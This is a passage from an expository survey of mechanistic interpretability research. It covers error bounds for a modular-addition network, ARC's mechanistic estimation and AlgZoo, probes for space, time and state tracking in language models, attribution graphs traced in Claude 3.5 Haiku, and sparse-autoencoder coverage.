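The right-hand side is the score the network needs. The neurons together approximate an integral, with each contributing one thin rectangle to the area under a curve. The midpoint gave the network half the angle of the sum, and the doubled shift in the output turns this into the full angle.

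With this formula, Yip and colleagues could limit the MLP's error on all inputs by going through the neurons once, instead of running the MLP on all 3,481 pairs. They proved that the sum differs from the integral by at most 48 to 70 per cent of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency. A limit below 100 per cent is informative, but the actual error was only 3 to 5 per cent, because the rectangles are too wide in some places and too narrow in others, and these errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues knew of no quick way to calculate how much they cancel, which prevented a tighter limit even for this network. Their limits apply to the integral and do not by themselves guarantee any level of accuracy.

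The same work corrected the pizza account. In the intact network, the clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variation in the logits and the pizza formula only 86 per cent, even though a network with fixed attention cannot multiply as a clock network does. The clock formula fits better because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency. This second response helps most when the two inputs are nearly opposite on the main circle, where the pizza method is weakest, and it makes the total look like the output of a clock. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the extra circles at these doubled frequencies but thought they mattered little to the predictions. Their test kept one circle at a time, which would have removed the effect of the second response.

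Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks. In 100 of them, every neuron they considered had the same main frequency in its input and output, as the explanation requires. The explanation therefore fits most networks of this type, but not every one that solves the task.

### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest estimating what the unexplained parts typically do instead of assuming the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, has made such estimates its main research programme. ARC's *Competing with sampling* judges an understanding of a network by whether it can be used to estimate the network's average behaviour at least as well as running the network on random inputs, with the same amount of computation. ARC calls its estimates mechanistic because they are deduced from the network's structure instead of generalised from examples.

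The advantage is clearest for rare events. Suppose a network does something dangerous only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of all three is one in 10¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate that probability directly, while estimating the three conditions separately takes about three million.

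ARC conjectures that every network has an explanation, not much longer than the list of its weights, that makes such estimates possible. To rule out explanations that simply contain the answer, ARC requires the explanation to work on average across many randomly chosen questions. The conjecture is still not fully precise, because ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". ARC expects many of these explanations to be as unreadable as the network itself, so their purpose would be to let an algorithm predict the network's behaviour, even if nobody understands the mechanism.

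### Networks with a few hundred parameters

In January 2026, ARC published a set of tiny trained networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, as a challenge to the field. ARC's *AlgZoo* describes three of them in detail. All three are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a small set of neurons. Their task is to identify the position of the second-largest number.

The smallest model takes two numbers as input and has ten parameters. Its output depends on whether a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ is positive, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ vary between regions of the plane. In most regions, the signs and relative sizes of the coefficients rule out any mistake. In the other two, the coefficients would have to be equal for perfect accuracy, but they differ by about one part in 2,000. From this, ARC used a handful of operations to calculate an error rate of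 about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs to give an equally accurate estimate.

ARC also uses what it calls surprise accounting to judge whether such an explanation is complete. It assigns a number of bits to each fact about the weights that has to be checked, with more bits for facts that would be less likely by chance. The near-equalities in the two regions add about 11 bits each, and the whole explanation comes to about 40. An explanation is complete if its total is no larger than the amount of selection that training applied to the weights, and ARC considers it plausible that this explanation meets that condition.

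The next network reads three numbers, has 32 parameters and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC could roughly match sampling by exploiting approximate symmetries in the weights, and believes that it more or less understands this network. The third reads ten numbers, has 16 neurons and 432 parameters, and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. ARC found that one neuron approximately tracks the largest number so far, with a short delay, and that others track the largest number when one recent input is left out. These quantities are useful because leaving out the largest number makes the second-largest the new maximum. ARC used this principle to build a larger network by hand, which is right 99 per cent of the time.

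But the account covers only 5 of the 16 neurons. Most of the others have dense connections that ARC could not interpret, and the errors in its approximations grow as it adds neurons. ARC has no mechanistic estimate of the network's accuracy that can compete with sampling, and would consider one a major breakthrough.

How well a network can be understood depends on more than its number of parameters. The transformer that adds modulo 113 has roughly 227,000, but most of its neurons repeat one formula at five frequencies, and the researchers could recognise that formula from mathematics. The 432-parameter network seems to have no such repetition in most of its neurons. ARC's standard is also stricter than Nanda and colleagues', because it requires calculating how often the network is right, including the effect of everything the explanation leaves out.

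ARC has been more successful with untrained networks. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) presents an algorithm that estimates the average output of networks with random weights and four hidden layers of 256 neurons. The algorithm tracks the approximate distribution of the activations from layer to layer without running the network on any input. In some cases it matches the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, and it can also estimate probabilities too small for sampling to detect. It works because random weights produce activations close to a normal distribution, so it needs to track only the simplest departures from one. Training can make more complicated departures important, and ARC does not yet know how to tell which ones to track.

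Neither proofs nor mechanistic estimates are close to working for large language models. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director gives the example of GPT-5.6 solving randomly generated mathematics problems. Researchers can measure its success rate by running it, but they cannot predict that rate by analysing how the model works. The same post puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete at about 10 per cent.

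## Places, dates and changing situations in language models

Language models learn from general text, and nobody can list the states of the world which that text describes. Researchers therefore check whether a model represents one part of the world for which they have independent records, such as the coordinates of cities. They also invent small situations in which they know the correct state at every step.

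### A map and a timeline in Llama 2

Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023) looked for representations of place and time in Meta's Llama 2 language models. They collected nearly 40,000 names of places around the world, 30,000 in the United States and 20,000 in New York City. They also collected names with dates, such as historical figures with their year of death. They gave the model each name alone, recorded the residual stream at the name's last token, and trained linear probes to predict the coordinates or date from it. The table gives the probes' R² on names held out from training.

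| Names | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Larger models had more accurate maps, and probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better than linear ones. Results were weakest for New York, probably because most places on that list are obscure.

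A high probe score can overstate what the model represents. Suppose the model has only a yes-or-no feature for each country. A latitude probe could give the feature for France a weight of 46 and the feature for Kenya a weight of 0, placing every town at the centre of its country. The probe would then have learned the map from its training labels. Gurnee and Tegmark tested for this by leaving one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. In the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probe usually put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates. When they left out a century of historical figures, the error hardly changed.

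Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model has coordinates of its own. They could not rule out that it instead uses a set of yes-or-no features for regions that cross national borders.

### Where the map comes from and whether the model uses it

Cities that are close together tend to appear in the same texts. Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed in 2009 that language encodes geography in this way, so one can draw a rough map from word statistics without a neural network. Gurnee and Tegmark reply that such maps covered only a few hundred well-known cities and matched the cities' true positions fairly weakly.

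A language model's map of places can be accurate even if the model learned it from word statistics. A name like "Nairobi" contains almost no information about where the city is, so most of the location information a probe finds must come from what the model learned in training. A more serious objection is that the model might never use the map.

To look for signs that the models use this information, Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe. They found single neurons that track location or date. In the smallest Llama 2 model, one neuron's activation had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Fixing this neuron at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a work was written. Setting one location neuron to zero did the most damage to predictions of climate types in Wikipedia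 articles. When they set another to zero, many of the worst-affected sentences called something the tallest or oldest in Europe.

These effects make sense for neurons that carry location and date. However, the date experiment used only one neuron and three works, and the lists of damaged predictions include only the most extreme cases. The effects show that some outputs depend on such neurons, but they don't establish that the model uses a map to work out, say, which of two cities is farther north.

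### Spatial relations and curved paths

Text describes relative positions more often than it gives coordinates. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a small Llama model sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, but the word "above" was in the sentence, so a probe could have done the same with the text alone.

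The arrangement of the relations is more informative. If the model represents them as directions in space, the vector for "above and to the right" should be close to the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right". When Tehenan and colleagues projected the vectors onto a few dimensions, the average cosine between these sums and the model's vectors for the combined relations was 0.99, but in the full activations it was only 0.40. The model therefore has some spatial structure, but most of each vector consists of something else.

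They also added the vector for a relation to the activations just before the model generated an object's position. The answer matched the added relation in all 100 cases for "above", "below" and "left", in 79 for "right", in 62 for "in front" and in 5 for "behind". Because the edit came immediately before the answer, a vector that only makes the word "above" more likely would have worked equally well. A better test would ask a question that depends on the position but doesn't name it, such as which object would get wet first in the rain.

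Evidence from other spatial tasks also suggests that models have no single map of space. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) reports that replacing activations in the middle layers changes a model's answers to spatial questions, but that the features for relations, orientation and coordinates overlap very little.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts with a natural order. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged its activations over questions with the same correct answer. The averages for the seven days formed a loop, as did those for the months, while those for letters and ages formed open curves. The model's output probabilities had the same shape, because the model gave neighboring days most of the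 probability it didn't give the correct day.

They then moved the activations gradually from one day to another. Along the loop from Tuesday to Friday, the model's answer passed through Wednesday and Thursday, whereas along a straight line the probability jumped between days that are not neighbours. Across all four concepts, outputs on the curved path were about 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs than those on the straight path. They also searched for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order, and the path they found bent towards the loop.

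This is good evidence that the shape of the representation affects the output. But the edits were at layer 28 of 32 and the averages were sorted by answer, so the loop may represent the answer the model is about to give rather than a calendar it uses to find that answer. Wurgaft and colleagues also cite recent work that traces the loop to statistics of the training text, where the names of neighbouring days occur in similar ways.

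### Keeping track of shuffled objects

Unlike the locations of cities, the situation described in a story or a computer program keeps changing. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies a simple case, in which someone repeatedly reorders a row of three or five objects. Each token stands for one reordering, and the model has to give the current order after each of 100 reorderings. Many other tasks, such as simulating a simple machine with a fixed set of states, can be converted into reorderings of five objects. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model, trained further on this task.

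Like OthelloGPT, these models have too few layers to update the row one shuffle at a time, so they combine shuffles with each other. Suppose the instructions are to swap the first two objects, swap the last two, swap the last two again, and swap the first two again. The first two instructions together turn any row XYZ into YZX, and the other two turn XYZ into ZXY. One layer can work out both results at the same time, and the next layer can combine them into a single instruction, which here leaves the row unchanged. Each further layer doubles the number of shuffles covered, so seven layers are enough for 100. Li, Guo and Andreas call this the associative algorithm.

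Other models added a shortcut. Any reordering can be made from swaps, and its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd, which is the same whichever swaps are used. To find the parity of a whole sequence, a model only has to count the odd reorderings, which takes a few layers however long the sequence is. With three objects, the parity rules out three of the six possible orders. In this parity-associative algorithm, the model then chooses among the rest by combining shuffles as before.

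Both kinds of model gave the same answers on ordinary sequences, so Li, Guo and Andreas had to examine their activations to tell them apart. They ran a model on two sequences that differed only in the first reordering, and copied the activations for the beginning of one sequence into the run on the other. In both kinds of model, they had to copy a longer stretch at deeper layers to change the answer, as expected if each layer doubles the span. In the models that used parity, copying activations in the middle layers produced answers with the wrong parity, because the correct parity had already reached the last position by another route. A linear probe could also read the parity from fairly early layers of these models, but in the others it could do so only at the last layer or not at all.

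The two algorithms also failed differently on long sequences. Every model was almost perfect up to roughly the length of its training sequences, then got much worse. In the associative models, the parity and the full order went wrong at the same length. In the parity-associative models, the full order went wrong first, and the parity stayed correct on somewhat longer sequences. The associative models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences than the parity-associative models did. Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which algorithm a model learned.

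The test results rule out step-by-step updating and match what each algorithm predicts, but they do not prove that the models carry out exactly these steps. Training also supplied the correct order after every shuffle, whereas OthelloGPT never received a board. Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use either algorithm to follow a situation described in ordinary language. Unlike shuffles, many events in a story cannot be undone. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) allows for such events by describing changes of state with monoids, mathematical structures in which an action need not have an inverse.

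### Maps that a model forms but does not use

A model in an unfamiliar setting has to learn the possible states from its prompt. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) poses a version of this problem. Core Francisco Park and colleagues introduced a simpler version in 2025. They put unrelated words on the squares of a grid and gave the model only a random walk, a long list in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. As the list gets longer, the model's activations for neighbouring words move closer together, until the grid is visible in them. Wurgaft and colleagues found that the model uses this grid to continue the walk. When they moved the activations across a surface fitted to the grid, its predictions moved smoothly from square to square.

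In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use the grid for anything else. They tested three sizes of Gemma 3 and one OLMo 2 model, and first changed only where the walk appeared. The models reliably continued with a valid word when the walk was at the start of their own reply. They often failed when it was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. The grid was about equally clear in the activations in both cases, so a worse representation of it can't explain the failures.

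Their next task required the models to use the map in a new way. After the walk, the prompt gave examples of a rule, such as a word followed by the word two squares below it, and then a new word to apply the rule to. Even on the smaller grid, with 16 squares, the models were right only about 40 per cent of the time. That is better than guessing among 16 words, so the map may have helped a little. But for a rule that moves one square, 40 per cent is barely better than naming a random neighbour from the walk, which would be right about a third of the time.

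The models could learn the rule itself. When Lepori and colleagues listed every word's coordinates in the prompt, the models were much more accurate, and some passed 75 per cent on the smaller grid. But the activations for the words reflected the grid less accurately in the examples of the rule than during the walk. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert in a context if one can read it from the activations but it does not affect the response.

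The architecture may be part of the reason. The early layers that process the rule cannot use a grid that forms late in the network, as OthelloGPT's finished board does. Lepori and colleagues suggest fixing this by making the representation available to earlier layers, but they have not tested the idea.

They also tested Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 models, which write out their reasoning before answering. These did better than the smaller models when the words were arranged in a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt included the coordinates, the two Gemini models made almost no errors. All of these models date from 2025 and newer ones are better, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now.

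### Examples that make a model use its map

A model can be prompted to use its map. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 complete demonstrations before the same kind of task. Each demonstration had its own walk, examples of the rule and answer, with the words in different places on the grid so that the model could not copy the answer. Accuracy rose in all nine models they tested, although linear probes recovered the grid about equally well with and without the demonstrations.

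They then erased the directions that encode the grid and compared the damage with that from erasing random directions. The difference was larger when the prompt contained demonstrations, so the models were relying on the grid more. They still relied on it only partly, and some of the improvement came from shortcuts such as eliminating unlikely words. The demonstrations also moved the grid into different directions, so a probe trained with demonstrations could not read the grid without them. A probe may therefore fail only because the model now encodes the grid in different directions.

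These results weaken claims based on probes alone, because the models' use of the grid changed while the probe scores barely changed. *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias* (2026) describes an extreme case in models that process both images and text. Adding another spatial option to a question led these models to choose wrong answers, but a probe could still recover the correct relation from their activations in 99.8 per cent of those cases.

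A single successful intervention isn't enough for a general claim either. The same grid can guide the next step of a walk but have little effect on a rule given a few lines later, so Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's causal condition has to specify a task as well as a state. For Llama 2's map of the world, a researcher could change a city's coordinates in the activations and check whether the model's answers about distance or direction change to match, or use an attribution graph to trace the path from the city's name to the answer. TaxiGPT had a good map and still made navigation errors, so failure at the task would not show that the map is missing.

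## Circuits traced in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Probes and edits work best when researchers already suspect what a model represents. In March 2025, a team at Anthropic published a method that starts from one of a model's answers and traces back to the features that led to it, without requiring such a guess. The team applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

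### Building an attribution graph

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a network but not how the network computes them. A transcoder instead learns to predict an MLP's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary, so it can take the MLP's place. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders. Each of their features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The estimated output of one layer's MLP is

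ŷ = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

where each a is the activation of a feature from that layer or an earlier one, and each d is the vector that the feature writes to that layer.

Replacing every MLP with such estimates gives a replacement model. Haiku's has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token. Replacement models make too many mistakes to study directly. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones.

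Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt. They add error terms for whatever the transcoder missed and copy the attention weights from the original model's run. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it doesn't show that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions:

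contribution = activation of the earlier feature × weight between the two features

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to a "Texas" feature has a weight of 2. It then contributes 3 × 2 = 6 to the Texas feature's input. If other features contribute −1 and the error terms contribute 0.5, the total input is 5.5. An attribution graph has a node for each active feature, input token, error term and likely output, and its arrows represent the contributions. Error terms have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

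The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes, which reduces the amount of behaviour the graph explains by about 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes can remain, so the researchers label the features and group those with similar roles by hand. They then suppress or activate whole groups in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

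### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The graph contained both a memorised link between the two cities and a longer route that identified the state first. In the longer route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin".

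Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for other places, although some that are not US states required a stronger edit.

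The edit supplied only the state, so Haiku must have a link from states to capitals that works for more than one state. This is evidence that it uses connected facts about geography, but not that it has a map, because the task requires no distances or directions. If someone asked Haiku to explain its answer, its explanation would presumably be that Dallas is in Texas and Austin is the capital of Texas. This would correctly describe the longer route but wrongly suggest that there was no shortcut.

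A medical example also had an intermediate step that the prompt did not mention. Lindsey and colleagues described to Haiku a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and abdominal pain, and asked which other symptom to check. Haiku suggested visual disturbances. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When they suppressed these features, Haiku's top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder and bile-duct disorders that it also represented as possible diagnoses.

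*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) uses this case to argue that attribution graphs can distinguish a superficial route to an answer from one that resembles understanding. The intervention supports that conclusion for this prompt, but the patient was a textbook case. In a harder case, Haiku suggested asking a man with signs of heart failure about chest pain. That answer came partly from features for a different heart condition, which the listed symptoms activated only weakly.

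### Two routes to 95

Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the graph estimates the size of the answer, going from features for numbers near 36 and near 60 to a feature for sums near 92. Another path uses the last digits to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The last-digit path goes through a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Ameisen and colleagues call such features lookup tables, and a short argument explains why the model needs them. A feature's input is the sum of a part g that depends on the first number and a part h that depends on the second. Therefore

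[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

A feature for "the sum is 5" needs a positive input for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If each digit contributes to the input separately, the inputs for these two sums have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs use the same digits in the same positions. The input must therefore also be positive for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which is 5. So the model has to recognise particular combinations of digits before it can represent their sum.

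When the researchers suppressed the features for a last digit of 6, the size estimate stayed mostly intact and Haiku answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place. But suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers. The experiments are better evidence that the two paths are separate than they are of each feature's precise role.

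Haiku's explanation of its method differs from what the tracing showed. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it got 95, its response described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. But when they traced how it had produced 95 in that conversation, they found the same features as before. They suggest that Haiku learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, while its way of adding developed separately in training.

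Haiku also uses its addition features outside explicit sums. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in a table of astronomical observations and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Haiku must therefore have used addition to predict the year, although the text contained no instruction to add.

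*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), by Yaniv Nikankin and others, had already found that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". It sorted neurons by simple rules about the numbers in the problem or the result, such as whether the result is between 4 and 6. Ameisen and colleagues found similar rules in Haiku and traced how the rules feed into each other, so they prefer the term "graph of heuristics". They also mention work by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, who found that language models represent a number's size and its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. Those results fit the clock method from modular addition.

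The two descriptions overlap, because the last digit of a number is its remainder after division by 10. But Haiku also has features for numbers that start with 95, which the clock method does not explain. The collection of rules is not compact either. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features are prominent in two-digit addition, although the transcoder may have split some general features into several specific ones. Haiku's arithmetic is accurate and reusable, but it isn't the single short procedure that Beckmann and Queloz require for their highest tier of understanding.

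### Counting characters to the end of a line

Many documents in a language model's training data have lines of limited width. To predict where a line ends, the model has to compute the line's current length, the maximum width and the length of the next word, although it receives only a list of tokens. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Haiku does this. In the paper's main example, the maximum width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so Haiku starts a new line.

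A linear probe on the activations after the first layer predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, although the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie on a twisting curve rather than a straight line. Six dimensions capture 95 per cent of the variation in these averages. Ten features cover the curve in overlapping stretches, such as 35 to 55 characters and 45 to 65, much as place cells cover a rat's surroundings. A straight line would make nearby counts hard to tell apart, and 150 perpendicular directions would use too many dimensions.

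Haiku represents the line width on a similar curve, and attention heads compare the two. A head rotates one curve so that it lines up with the other at a particular offset. If the offset is 8, for example, the head's attention score is high when the count is about 42 and the width is 50. Several heads with different offsets together estimate how many characters remain. The model then represents this estimate and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

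Removing the six dimensions from an early layer greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. Gurnee and colleagues also replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for other counts, which changed whether the model broke the line before "aluminum". They found character sequences, which they call visual illusions, that disrupted the count by diverting attention heads.

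These results are strong evidence that Haiku tracks a simple kind of layout that it never sees. If Haiku explained the line break as the result of counting 42 characters and subtracting them from 50, its explanation would include the right quantities but wrongly suggest an exact count. Probes trained to identify the count after the first layer were typically off by five characters.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried probes and activation patching without a graph and made little progress. They had been looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. They learned from the graph which quantities to look for. But they could not use it to explain how the model compares the count with the width, because that happens in the attention weights, which the graph treats as fixed, so they studied the attention heads separately.

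Other researchers have looked for the counting curve in different models. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* describes a small transformer, trained on text with a fixed line width, in which the curve appeared when the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the curve had no effect early in training but did more damage as the curve formed. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that a model's size alone does not determine how well it predicts line breaks. HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026) reproduces part of the work on open models, including Llama 3.1 8B, but disputes part of Anthropic's account.

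### How much a graph leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the circuits they describe include only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples are successes, so they show that such circuits exist in Haiku but not how common they are.

Error terms account for part of what the graphs leave out. The transcoder for Haiku has a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent. For one example graph from the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report a score of 0.61 for the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the input tokens entirely through features. A more lenient measure, which gives partial credit for each step, gave 0.80. In some cases, error terms hide almost all of the computation. When someone scrambled the letters in a request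 for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace why Haiku refused.

These scores don't measure what the graphs leave unexplained by holding attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but did not explain how the model knew that 1945 was correct. Through further interventions, they identified three features that mark the correct option and affect the answer, but their explanation of how attention uses these features is still a conjecture. The graphs also omit inactive features. Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and it may answer a question because a familiar name has suppressed them.

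The interventions are also a weaker check than they appear. To change the output, the researchers often have to set features to negative multiples of their normal activation instead of zero. They usually try several layers and choose the one with the largest effect. An edit is also almost certain to confirm a direct link between two features, because it relies on the same fixed weights as the graph, so the real test is whether later features and the output change as predicted.

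Ameisen and colleagues tested this more systematically. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. They also applied the same disturbance to the 18-layer model and its replacement. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably over the following layers. Long chains in a graph therefore need more evidence than short ones.

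Cross-layer features can also skip steps that the network takes. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read but possibly less accurate. For the Dallas prompt, the cross-layer transcoder's tendency to shorten chains makes the route through Texas more credible, but part of the apparent shortcut from Dallas to Austin could come from the transcoder.

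### A test on a known mechanism

The method is easier to judge on a task whose mechanism researchers already know. In 2023, Michael Hanna and colleagues partly explained how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". They found MLP neurons that favour years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features on the same model and examined the most influential features.

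Circuit tracing found relevant features without the laborious experiments of the original study, but the result was messier. The feature with the strongest effect on the answer "18" favoured years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 as the end of a war that began in 1790. Another contributed only when the starting year was 1711. A third influential feature favoured small numbers. A fourth promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it was active before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

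This test partly succeeded. Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, and combining several prompts might have removed some irrelevant ones. The researchers also calculated each feature's effect on the output separately, although features may work differently in combination. They did not test the features by intervening on them. The messiness could come from the transcoder, from the way they selected and measured features, or from parts of the mechanism that the 2023 study missed.

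Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability research, hosts further replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. The researchers reproduced many of the findings on open models, so the method does not depend on Anthropic's own models or software.

Most of the newer improvements reduce the manual work. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person usually needs one to two hours to understand a graph when the method works. Human labels can also be wrong. Even for addition, the team at first labeled the feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for sums that end in 5. They could correct such mistakes by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, but most subjects can't be tested exhaustively.

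*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) has a language model write four or five variations of a prompt, such as the one about Dallas, with the same structure but different places or concepts. Comparing a feature's activity across these variations helps identify its role. *ADAG* (2026) automates the whole process for questions about state capitals. It sorts features into 64 groups by what activates them and what they affect, writes descriptions of the groups, and can score human descriptions with the test it uses for its own. Automation makes it practical to study many more prompts, but it can't restore information that the graph lacks. For example, the probe-prompting study's graphs still treated attention as fixed.

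## Attempts to describe every part of a large model

An attribution graph explains how a model reached a single answer. To explain a whole model, researchers would need a list of parts that are each simple enough to understand and that together do everything the model does. They have looked for these parts in dictionaries of features learned from activations, in new networks trained to have few connections, in pieces of an existing network's weights, and in its neurons.

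The usual measure of progress is coverage, the share of a network's behaviour or parts that a mechanistic account explains. In October 2026, one researcher estimated that about 90 per cent of the neurons in a large language model each have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Both could be right, because the estimates measure different things.

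### Dictionaries of features

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and others at Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. A person scored how well an explanation fitted each neuron and each entry in the dictionaries that the autoencoders learned, on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median entry scored 12. For several years afterwards, most researchers looked for units in learned dictionaries instead of neurons.

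Adly Templeton and others at Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, using dictionaries of up to 34 million entries for one layer in the middle of the model. The Golden Gate Bridge feature came from this work. Fewer than 300 entries were active on a typical token, and together they accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. But many features were missing from the dictionaries. Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, yet the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60 per cent of them. Rarer concepts need larger dictionaries, and the team expected that finding every feature this way would take far more computing power than training the model did.

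A stricter test is to run the model with the reconstructed activations in place of the real ones and measure how much worse it predicts. Leo Gao and others at OpenAI did this for GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million entries. GPT-4 then predicted only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that the best sparse autoencoders of the time usually made a model perform like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

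The damage looks smaller when measured by the loss itself. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, of which 1.7 comes from the unpredictability of the text and can't be removed, and suppose that ten times as much compute removes 30 per cent of the rest. With a tenth of the compute, the removable part would be 0.3 / 0.7 = 0.43 instead of 0.3, and the total loss would be 2.13. A dictionary that raises the loss from 2.0 to 2.13 has therefore cancelled the benefit of nine tenths of the training compute. Such conversions are rough because, as Neel Nanda replied to Bushnaq, the right curve for a given model is hard to find. They also apply to a dictionary at a single layer, while studying circuits requires dictionaries at several layers at once, which may do more damage.

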